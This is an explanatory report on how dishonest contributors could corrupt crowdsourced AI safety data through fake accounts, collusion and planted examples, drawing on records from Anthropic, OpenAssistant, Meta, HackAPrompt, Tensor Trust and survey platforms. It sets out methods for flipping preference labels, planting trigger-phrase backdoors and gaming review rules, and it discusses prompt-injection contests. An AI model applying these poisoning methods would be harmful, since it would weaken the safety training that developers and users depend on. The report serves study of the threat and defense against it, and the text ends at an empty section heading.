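# Sybil Attacks and Collusion in Crowdsourced AI Safety Data

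## How safety data is crowdsourced and what dishonest contributors can change

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train a model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which requires judgements about which answers are good and which are harmful. Companies crowdsource many of these judgements by splitting the work into small tasks and giving them to a large pool of outside contributors, most of whom they never meet.

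Safety work draws on two kinds of crowdsourced data. Red-team data are prompts and conversations that people write to make a model misbehave, often with ratings of its replies. Preference data record which of two or more replies a person judged better or less harmful. Dishonest contributors can distort both kinds by running many accounts, agreeing on answers in advance, or submitting examples chosen to change what the model learns. There is plenty of evidence that contributors cheat for money but little that they cheat to change a model's behaviour, and findings about the first are weak evidence of the second.

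The contributors are a mixed group. The AI company Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models partly on data from data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in, according to a company statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. For a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, paid workers did preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to Anthropic documentation reproduced by the policy archive ConductAtlas. AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that they have not completely replaced human data, which companies often regard as a substantial competitive advantage.

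### From a contributor's screen to a trained model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected one such dataset. A contributor reads the instructions, writes a short description of the planned attack and starts a conversation with an AI assistant. The opening message might ask for help with a threatening letter to a neighbour. The contributor then sees two replies from the same model. If one drafts the letter and the other declines, the contributor marks the first as more harmful. Showing two replies doubles the chance of catching bad behaviour at each turn and produces a labelled pair. After about four turns, the contributor rates the attack's success from 0 to 4.

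Other people may then review the item. After the 38,961 attacks in this collection were gathered, three reviewers read each attack in a sample of 1,000 to measure how much people agreed. The great majority of attacks therefore had only the rating given by the person who wrote them.

Anthropic used the labelled pairs to train a model that gives a reply a lower score the more harmful it is. Anthropic then used the scores to pick the two least harmful of sixteen candidate replies and to train the assistant itself. The researchers also used the scores as one measure of how well each version of the assistant withstood attack. Wrong labels could therefore have made the assistant worse and also made that measure less likely to show it.

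An item can also end up in a test set or in someone else's training set. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 red-teaming practitioners, ten of whom reused existing datasets to build new attacks or to train or evaluate models. One chose a dataset because earlier publications had used it. Through such reuse, a bad item in a popular public dataset can spread to many other projects without anyone checking it again.

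Commercial data collection often goes through a vendor. In the arrangement Lambert describes, the developer agrees on detailed instructions with a data company, which recruits the workers and delivers weekly batches over, say, six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. It can inspect the data but may know very little about who produced it.

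### What one flipped label does

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to score replies, and developers use it to train another model. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(a) for the score of reply a and r(b) for the score of reply b. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a 2-point lead for reply a gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

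Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For a pair in which the contributor preferred a, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

L = −log σ(r(a) − r(b)).

In the threatening-letter case, a is the refusal, since the contributor marked the other reply as more harmful. If a dishonest contributor instead marks the refusal as more harmful, the two scores swap places in the formula and the loss grows by exactly r(a) − r(b). If the reward model already scores the refusal 2 points higher, the loss on the pair rises from about 0.13 to 2.13.

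A flipped label can affect training more than an honest one, because a pair changes the scores more when the model predicted its label badly. When the model already favors the correct response by 2 points, an honest label pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.12. A flipped label pushes them together with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much. The formula does not account for the possibility that the contributor lied.

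Honest labels limit the effect of false ones, however. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 90 prefer the refusal. The loss is lowest when the refusal scores about 2.2 higher than the other response. If ten of the 90 flip their answers, the best gap shrinks to about 1.4 and the refusal still wins. The attacker needs more than 40 flips to reverse the order. In practice, few pairs get close to 100 judgements, and a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to similar ones, so an attacker gains by concentrating false labels on one subject. If 300 of 100,000 comparisons concern one dangerous subject, flipping 200 of them corrupts two thirds of the direct evidence on that subject but changes only 0.2% of the data.

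In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the language model. A reply's score is then how much more probable the reply has become since training began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, shows that its updates also give more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly, so a flipped label has the same advantage there.

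### Sybil attacks, collusion and planted examples

In a Sybil attack, one person or group operates many accounts that a system counts as separate people. If a platform sends each item to three reviewers and follows the majority, someone who controls two of the accounts decides the outcome. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are practically always possible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities.

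Collusion occurs when real people who should judge independently coordinate their answers. Three workers with one genuine account each might agree in a group chat to always mark the first reply as more harmful, so that they can skip the reading. All three would pass an identity check, and a platform that pays for agreement would rate them as excellent reviewers. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), which is about AI agents, uses a wider definition that includes tacit coordination, where shared incentives align the parties' behaviour without any communication between them. For human contributors, it seems better to treat that case separately, because workers who each discover the same shortcut have not coordinated, even if their answers look just like those of the group chat.

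A planted example is an item that someone submits to change what a model learns or how a test scores it. Planting examples takes only one account. A contributor might write fifty prompts asking for a dangerous recipe, put the same odd phrase into each, and mark the reply that gives the recipe as the less harmful one. The contributor hopes that the model will comply when such a request contains the phrase and still refuse otherwise. A planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger is called a backdoor. Data poisoning is the wider term for changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

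An ambitious attacker would combine these methods. One person with thirty accounts could submit the fifty prompts from ten of them, use the other twenty to approve the prompts in review, and perhaps pay a few genuine workers to approve them too.

### Spammers and saboteurs

A spammer submits careless or automated work only to get paid. Ganguli and colleagues found workers repeatedly filling in the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", which produces attacks quickly but gives the developer little information. A saboteur submits wrong or deliberately chosen data to affect the model. Researchers in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, make the same distinction. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) separates participants who poison the model from free-riders who send in stale or low-effort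 updates and collect the reward.

A spammer saves effort on every item, so they make errors on easy items as well as hard ones. Gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer mixed in to test contributors, therefore have a fair chance of catching them. A saboteur, by contrast, can work carefully on nearly every item and lie only on the few that matter to their goal.

However, the harm contributors do depends only loosely on what they intend. Spammers who choose at random mostly add noise to the scores, but if they all choose the longer reply because it looks more thorough, they unintentionally train the reward model to score longer replies higher. A wrong label also doesn't show why someone gave it, so counting bad labels isn't enough to count attacks.

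### What the attacker controls and wants

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how an attacker might sign up as an annotator, create fake accounts, compromise honest users' devices or pay existing annotators. Because each route takes resources, they limit how many labels the attacker can flip. The attackers they consider range from one who knows the whole dataset and the model's design to one who knows only part of the data and nothing about the model.

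A dishonest contributor may not find it hard to get hired. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors held about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. It was concerned that such a person could question a model with the biological-weapons filters off, though its review found no clearly concerning misuse. The same job would also have let that person submit data.

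An attacker's size should be measured both by the share of accounts they control and by the share of data they submit, because the two can differ widely. For example, an attacker with 10 of 1,000 accounts controls 1% of them, but supplies about a fifth of the data if each of those 10 submits 500 items and every other account submits 20.

It matters just as much which parts of the collection process the attacker controls. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can change labels but not texts, because the developer supplies the texts in ordinary preference collection. Red-team collection gives an attacker more control, since contributors write the prompts as well as choosing between the replies. An attacker who controls reviews can approve planted items or reject honest ones. Where contributors can pick their own topics or skip items freely, an attacker can concentrate a small budget on one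 subject.

| Aim | What the attacker submits | Control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusals | Comparisons that mark the compliant reply as less harmful | Labels |
| Excessive refusals | Comparisons that mark helpful replies to innocent questions as harmful | Labels, and prompts or choice of tasks |
| A backdoor | Prompts with a trigger, and labels that reward the planted behaviour | Prompts and labels |
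| A biased test | Test items that suit or hurt a particular model, or false ratings of its replies | Prompts or reviews |
| A better rank | Votes for one developer's model on a public comparison site | Labels, and a way to recognise the model |
| Pay | Whatever the platform accepts soonest | An account |

A spammer wants only the pay, but a saboteur may collect it too, which makes the attack cheaper and gives the saboteur an ordinary reason to have an account.

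### Why attack data is hard to police

A strange submission is a warning sign on most labelling jobs, but developers collecting adversarial safety data ask for strange submissions. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) uses prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, an open crowdsourcing challenge whose participants looked for innocent-sounding requests that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. The text of a good entry gives no sign of what it will do, and much the same is true of a good planted example. Repeated text isn't a reliable sign of dishonesty either. The challenge's 6,105 prompts fell to 3,748 after the researchers removed duplicates, so a filter that treated repetition as proof of a Sybil attack would have flagged many prompts in a collection meant to gather honest attacks.

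The labels are no easier to check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that preference data are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let contributors decide what it meant. When the three reviewers and the original attacker rated the same attacks for success, their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating brought it to at most 0.55. Raters may also have lacked the knowledge to judge some of the conversations. Someone who doesn't know chemistry can't easily tell whether a recipe for methamphetamine would work, and so how harmful the reply is.

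Because honest reviewers disagree so much, a false label can pass as an unusual opinion, and Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual inspection can't reliably identify the poisoned items. Gold questions help less here than elsewhere, because a developer can write them only for cases with a clear answer. A saboteur can answer all of them correctly and give false labels only in cases where honest reviewers disagree.

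## What the records of red-team and feedback collections show

People who run a collection can see how much each account submits, what moderators delete and whom they ban, and several have published parts of this record. The published parts contain plenty of shortcuts and abuse, but only one owner, Microsoft, blamed a coordinated group for what its model did. The model was Tay, a chatbot released in 2016.

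### A few people wrote most of Anthropic's attacks

Anthropic recruited 324 workers in the United States for its 2022 red-team dataset. It found 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, two online marketplaces for freelance work. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Those workers averaged roughly 620 attacks each, compared with about 28 for each of the others.

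Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which encouraged volume. Most could finish at least two sets an hour. A worker who used the insult template and finished a set in ten minutes would have earned three times as much per hour as one who took thirty. Ganguli and colleagues attributed the templates to this incentive. A high count doesn't prove that someone took shortcuts, though, since many workers told the researchers that they enjoyed the task.

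Anthropic trained the model that scores replies for harm on comparisons from 17,739 attacks, all against the same version of its assistant. Workers were assigned a version at random, so an average prolific worker would have written about 280 of these attacks, or 1.6%. But workers chose their own subjects, so a hostile one could have supplied a much larger share of the attacks on a single subject. In the whole dataset, the researchers found a cluster of 916 attacks that asked for personal information. A worker who added 620 more would have written 40% of the enlarged cluster and marked the more harmful reply in each of those 620 attacks. To submit that many without any account exceeding an ordinary contributor's output, the worker would have needed 22 accounts.

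The checks would probably have missed a worker who lied on one subject and worked honestly on the rest. Reviewers read 500 of the 17,739 attacks, less than 3%. They rated each attack's success and tagged its topic, but did not repeat the worker's choice between the two replies. Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether prolific or unusually skilled workers had driven their main results, and found no significant influence. Those results were averages of how well each type of model resisted attack, so the test provides little evidence about workers who lied on only one subject.

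Checking is easier when a few workers write many of the attacks. A random sample of 1,000 attacks would include about 16 from each prolific worker, enough to expose someone who lied constantly. If a worker lied in only one attack out of twenty, the sample would contain, on average, less than one false item from that worker.

### OpenAssistant's rules and how fake accounts could use them

OpenAssistant was an open project to build a chat assistant without a large company's budget. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations and rated and ranked one another's replies, producing 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. As at Anthropic, a few volunteers did much of the work.

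The volunteers were unpaid but earned points and places on leaderboards. They received many of the points only after other users had ranked a reply highly or confirmed that it wasn't spam, and they could lose points if others voted a reply down. Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes against them. Moderators could also delete a single message or everything a user had written.

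Some volunteers cheated anyway. The organisers banned users who pasted in answers from ChatGPT, and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues admit that these measures can't catch all such text, and they suspect that some users entered data automatically. So points and a public ranking may be enough to make some people take shortcuts even when they aren't paid.

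The moderation removed crude abuse. In a sample of 74,781 messages, moderators and volunteers had deleted 3,422, and toxicity-detection software scored the deleted messages higher on average in all six of its categories. The average obscenity score was 1.97% for deleted messages and 0.57% for those that stayed. Both figures are low, and Kilcher and colleagues suggest that people also deleted messages for factual errors or bad grammar. A planted example could be polite, grammatical and mostly accurate, so the removal of abusive messages is only weak evidence that moderation would catch deliberate sabotage.

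The next table shows how fake accounts could exploit OpenAssistant's published settings, based on an analysis of the rules rather than records of attacks.

| Rule | What fake accounts could do | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three users review each reply, which needs a score of 0.6 | Approve a planted reply or reject an honest one | Two of the three reviewers |
| More than four red flags delete a reply | Remove honest answers on a chosen subject | Five |
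| Three users rank competing replies | Submit identical rankings with the planted reply on top | Two of the three rankers |
| Other users' votes decide many of the points | Vote for one another and climb the leaderboards | Two or more |
| The Trollboard adds up complaints against each user | Complain about an honest volunteer, or spread bad items over many accounts so that none ranks high | Depends on how many complaints other users attract |

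The figure for reviews assumes that the score is the share of reviewers who approve.

The attacker still has to get those accounts chosen. If the platform picks reviewers at random and the attacker controls a share f of them, the chance of getting at least two of the three places is

3f² − 2f³.

An attacker who controls a tenth of the reviewers decides 2.8% of reviews, and one who controls three tenths decides about 22%. An attacker with only a few accounts would therefore gain little under random review.

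Red flags look like a weaker point. Users could label any message, so five accounts could choose their target without waiting for the platform to assign it. Deleting a reply also removes everything other people wrote beneath it. However, deletion can only remove data, and the project kept deleted messages, so moderators could have restored them once they noticed.

An attacker would have gained little from false points beyond status. But Kilcher and colleagues considered giving high-ranking users preferred access to the more engaging tasks. Under that rule, accounts that voted for one another could have won more influence over the data as well as a better rank.

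### Hostile users and honest votes

In August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online for adults in the United States, who could talk to it and mark each reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Meta then had crowdworkers judge the public's messages. In an early sample, the crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages as poor, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, drew on a larger set of 227,637 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged each message in their sample, and the majority decided its rating. They rated 33.6% of the public's messages as bad, about twice the rate for the chatbot's replies. Roughly three in ten of the bad messages contained inappropriate content. Slightly more ignored what the chatbot had just said, which is poor conversation rather than an attack.

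The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier, which detects offensive text, flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 60,000 conversations exceeded this threshold, which Xu and colleagues describe as relatively arbitrary. Crowdworkers rated 54.5% of the public's messages in these conversations as bad, compared with 24.6% in the others.

If Meta wants to train on this feedback, the votes matter more than the insults, because a vote marks a reply as one to imitate or avoid. Hostile users' votes were more reliable than their messages suggest. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked and 76.6% of the replies that had no vote. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. A like in an adversarial conversation was therefore weaker evidence of a good reply, but crowdworkers still approved of liked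 replies more often than replies with no vote. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations may well be genuine.

This is one of the few findings that bear directly on the difference between abuse and sabotage. Many people who insult a chatbot apparently still vote honestly, so a developer who filtered out rude users would lose honest votes and might still keep saboteurs who were polite. The averages can't rule out a small group that deliberately voted falsely.

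Xu and colleagues dropped public votes from users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions, then trained a reward model on the rest. Even so, it judged replies correctly 82.0% of the time, against 88.8% for one trained on about a quarter as many crowdworker judgements. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, because people doing the same paid task supplied the test answers.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the clearest case of a group acting together. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Peter Lee, then a Microsoft vice president, wrote that a coordinated attack by some users had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but he did not name the vulnerability or say how many people took part. Press reports described a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed. A post produced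 that way would embarrass Microsoft without changing what Tay had learned. The incident is good evidence that groups will organise to make a chatbot misbehave, but much weaker evidence that they poisoned Tay's data.

### Attack contests

Contests and games offer prizes or status for breaking a model, which gives people a reason to open extra accounts. But the organisers can often check automatically whether an attack worked, which is an advantage over preference collections.

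HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, asked contestants to override a model's instructions and make it print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) report in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. The organisers reran every competition entry on the chosen model before scoring it, so contestants could not pass off failed attacks as successes. Anthropic's data collection lacked this safeguard, since a dishonest worker could mark either reply as the more harmful one. A cheat in HackAPrompt could still distort the mix of attacks, for instance by flooding the dataset with one technique.

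Contestants could form teams of up to four and submit up to 500 entries a day. The prizes were worth $37,500, including $5,000 in cash for first place and between $500 and $4,000 for each of the next four. A second account would have doubled a contestant's daily allowance and might have won a second prize. It would also have been hard to spot from the text, because contestants who followed the rules submitted near-copies and machine-edited prompts too. The scoring rewarded short prompts, so teams kept trimming attacks that already worked, and Schulhoff and colleagues report that some teams automated part of this.

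Tensor Trust is an online game in which each player writes instructions to guard a virtual bank account, and other players try to get the model to grant access. In *Tensor Trust* (2023), Toyer, Watkins and colleagues released 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct. The researchers asked players in the terms of use not to run bots. They banned a few accounts for repeated and serious violations, giving the example of a player who clearly meant to spread racial slurs.

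Many of the repeats have an innocent explanation, because the game showed players the full text of every attack against them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed a longer record of 563,349 attacks and 5,329 accounts. They compared each attack that a player received with up to five others that were circulating among similar players at the time but had not reached that player. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defences, compared with 0.03% of the attacks in the comparison group. Of the successful attacks of the main type, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had received before first using it. Here too, a filter for repeated text would have flagged many honest players who had only reused attacks that had beaten them.

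Chen and colleagues counted 637 cases in which a player reused an attack within ten minutes of receiving it, more than a sixth of all the reuse they found within a week. They say these cases could reflect one person operating two accounts. Excluding them lowered the main estimate, the extra chance that a player reuses a successful attack, from 8.8 to 7.5 percentage points.

The 637 cases don't give the number of Sybil accounts, however, or even a limit on it, because an active player could easily copy a good attack in under ten minutes, and someone with two accounts could wait an hour. Another 29% of the received attacks came from pairs of players who had each attacked the other at least five times. Most of these pairs may have been rivals, but one person practising with two accounts would produce the same pattern.

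When Toyer and colleagues built a test set from the game, they discarded any attack that a player had used against only one account, on the assumption that it wouldn't work elsewhere. A player could have passed this filter by also attacking a spare account of their own. The later steps were much harder to game, since the researchers paired each attack with randomly chosen defences, kept only pairs in which the attack beat at least two of three models, and read the remaining pairs by hand. Fake accounts can't make an attack work against a defence that somebody else wrote. The final set had 775 examples.

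*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a later contest that received 461,640 submissions, which were emails with hidden instructions for a model. Only 208,095 of the prompts were distinct, partly because teams tried the same one at several levels. Some participants also sent messages that weren't attacks, to see how the defences reacted. The organisers sorted part of the data and could not tell whether 23,911 submissions contained an attack. If they can't always tell what a submission was meant to do, they are unlikely to be able to tell whether its author meant to mislead them.

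### Why the records can't count people

The released files identify contributors in different ways, and none of the identifiers reliably stands for one person.

| Collection | Items | Identifier in the released data | What it may stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team data | 38,961 attacks | Participant number | One account on a work platform |
| HackAPrompt's practice file | 560,161 prompts | Session | One visit, so a person may have many |
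| Tensor Trust | 563,349 attacks | Player number | One game account |
| *LLMail-Inject* | 461,640 submissions | Team number | One person or several |

HackAPrompt's practice file holds about 93% of the competition's prompts, and Schulhoff and colleagues call it completely anonymous. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) reproduces the file's columns. They include a session identifier and a time but nothing that links two sessions to the same person, so a contestant who came back on thirty days could look like thirty people.

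Other files can also lead readers to count several people as one, because four teammates or a family with one game account can share an identifier. The number of people can therefore be higher or lower than the number of identifiers. If one careful person had operated all 50 of the prolific accounts in Anthropic's data and varied their style, the released file could look the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it can't be ruled out from the file alone.

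Intent is harder still to establish, because nobody knows how often these checks would catch a saboteur. Suppose that moderators examine 324 contributors and find none. If they catch every saboteur they examine, a standard calculation puts the true rate below about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. The calculation solves

(1 − qd)³²⁴ = 0.05,

where q is the share of saboteurs and d is the chance of catching one. If d is only 10%, the same clean result allows a rate of up to about 9%, or some 30 of the 324. None of these collections included saboteurs whom the organisers had planted to measure d, so silence in the records is compatible with no sabotage and with a fair amount of it.

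Organisers often hold better evidence than they release. Toyer and colleagues stored players' IP addresses and browser versions to prevent abuse, but promised to keep them out of any public dataset. This protects the players, but outside researchers who download the attacks can't check whether two accounts shared a connection.

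## Fraud on paid labelling platforms

The best measurements of cheating by paid workers come from academic surveys, because researchers can record the connection and typing data that public AI datasets leave out. These researchers recruit participants on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform built mainly for research. Public evidence about cheating at companies that sell labels to AI developers comes mostly from journalism, leaked documents and interviews.

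Measured rates of fraud range from about 1% to more than 80%, depending on the platform and on what the researchers counted. Nearly all of it looks like an attempt to earn money with less work. However, one contributor told a reporter that they had chosen bad answers on purpose.

### How often workers let a chatbot answer

For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained ChatGPT histories and records of completed studies from 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least once a week. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They picked out every submission during which the worker had messaged ChatGPT, then had an AI model judge whether the chatbot had supplied any part of an answer. It had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% of the total, and the rate did not rise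 over the period.

At least once, 68.4% of workers had used ChatGPT on a study, a much higher share than that of assisted submissions, but most did so rarely. Twenty-one people made 64.1% of the assisted submissions, about 217 each, while the other 387 averaged fewer than seven. Without those 21 people, 0.4% of submissions would have been assisted. A platform that could identify such workers early would prevent most assisted submissions, but someone who cheats once or twice leaves little evidence.

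The AI model's mistakes probably don't change the overall rate much. It agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 submissions, and it had to judge only the 12,564 that overlapped with a ChatGPT message. If it were wrong on 12% of those, always in the same direction, the overall rate would move by about 0.2 percentage points. A bigger gap is that the estimate leaves out other chatbots, which three quarters of the workers also used more than once a month. Even if those had helped with as many submissions as ChatGPT did, the rate would reach only 2%. Everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user, which may make the estimate too high for Prolific as a whole. But people who cheat often may have been less willing to share their histories, which would make it too low.

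Asking workers about AI use is much less reliable. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed another 2,500 people on Prolific and asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study; 11.3% said yes. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Some lists included a statement about using AI, so the researchers could estimate AI use by comparing the average counts for lists with and without it, without learning any individual's answer. That estimate was 14.2%, too close to 11.3% to show a real difference.

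Both figures look too low. About 63% of surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had let it help with a study, at least 43% of all workers should have said yes. Hiding individual answers barely raised the figure, so fear of punishment is probably not the main explanation. Workers may forget that they once pasted in a question, or may not think of it as help. The people who shared their histories had also completed an average of more than 1,700 studies each, so they had many chances to try it.

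Workers rarely lost pay for cheating. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 cases that had a payment decision and in which the worker's chat contained instructions banning AI. The worker was paid in all 60.

Prolific's optional detector for AI answers covers only open-ended questions, but more than half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Preference data consist largely of choices between replies. If many contributors ask the same chatbot which reply is better, the developer pays for human judgements but receives repeated answers from one model.

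Chatbot answers can weaken a real pattern in the data or create a false one, depending on what the chatbot says. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses shrank an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the same 10% loss that would occur if the assisted answers contained no information about the effect. Another simulation, by Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick, assumed AI help with 4.4% of responses and projected that it would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

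### Why Mechanical Turk looks so much worse

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants whose copying and pasting suggested they had used a chatbot, as well as those who said they had. They flagged 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Mechanical Turk.

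With so few participants, the true Prolific rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but chance can't explain the gap between the platforms. The Mechanical Turk figure is still uncertain, because Xu and Malkin had no confirmed cases to check their rules against. Some people may have been clicking at random when they reported using AI. Their answers would still be worthless, but for a different reason.

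The survey also provides rare evidence of possible Sybil attacks. Twenty of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants (40.8%) had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. Xu and Malkin suggest that this may indicate coordination. But people who share an office or network service could also have related addresses, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 20 accounts belonged to the same person.

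Blocking copy and paste seems to have pushed some workers from using AI to giving useless answers. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for a further 51 people on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. Useless answers then became common, as one would expect if some workers were spammers, with 29.4% of the group giving responses such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

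Mechanical Turk had these problems before the current chatbots appeared. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of its workers used a language model to summarise text, a task chatbots do especially well. Before that, researchers worried about bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how the psychologist Leib Litman found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted to earn money from surveys. Litman also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

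Fraud is harder to detect from the text alone. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compares manual checks with an automatic AI detector in four datasets. In one comparison, the detector gave a 0% chance of AI writing to ten responses that the researchers had found suspicious. In another, it flagged ten responses that they had judged legitimate.

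*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced free text had noticed AI-written responses. The most common clue was a writing style that seemed like AI, and only nine of the 44 had learned of the AI use from the workers. The number of researchers who notice AI text is therefore a poor measure of how much of it they receive.

### People or programs

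An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, could let one operator run many accounts at once. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers detected automated responses from 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and from no more than 1% on any other platform.

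Even the Mechanical Turk responses that Gordon's team flagged probably came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades, rather than from chatbots. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the team had three chatbots take the survey, they did better than people on nearly every measure, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

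In a trial before the study, Gordon's detector caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With so few human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so the few detections outside Mechanical Turk could all be mistakes. The trial is also weak evidence of how well the detector would catch an agent built to defeat it, because it used four well-known chatbots and one agent of Prolific's own.

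Prolific has a financial interest in the study's findings. It built the detector, paid for the study and employs two of the researchers. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, promises customers twice their money back for any response from an AI agent. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, declined to join the study and objected that outsiders can't test the detector.

Work by a different team offers some support, however. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) summarises work by Can Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of agents passed a video check.

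*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another 2026 preprint, gives much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to catch AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But people probably pay more attention with a researcher in the room than they do at home, so human carelessness may account for some of the online failures.

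The survey company CloudResearch, which also builds detection tools, counts a broader group that it calls problematic or fraudulent respondents. The table compares these estimates.

| Source | What it counted | Sample | Rate | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 712,930 submissions by 408 Prolific workers | 1.0% | Covers regular ChatGPT users and no other chatbot |
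| Xu and Malkin | Participants with signs of AI use | 50 on Prolific, 49 on Mechanical Turk | 8% and 83.7% | Small samples and no confirmed cases |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Automated respondents | 5,200 people on ten platforms | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere | Outsiders can't test the detector |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Participants who failed tests for AI | Seven platforms | 6–41% | Inattentive people may fail too |
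| CloudResearch | Problematic or fraudulent respondents | 1,962 people on three platforms | 18–32% | Broad category, and the company sells in this market |

None of these five rates measures sabotage, because a saboteur who wrote every answer personally and pasted nothing would be counted as an honest worker in all of them.

People could in principle use agents for sabotage as well as for pay. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. It could also shift a poll's result in a chosen direction when instructed to. Running it through many accounts would be a Sybil attack with planted answers.

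In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the agent only had to complete surveys that Westwood gave it. On a managed platform, an agent would also need an account with a believable history, and the platform would compare its devices and behaviour across studies. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is fair. It would be weaker if an attacker could buy or rent an account that already has a history.

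### The trade in labelling accounts

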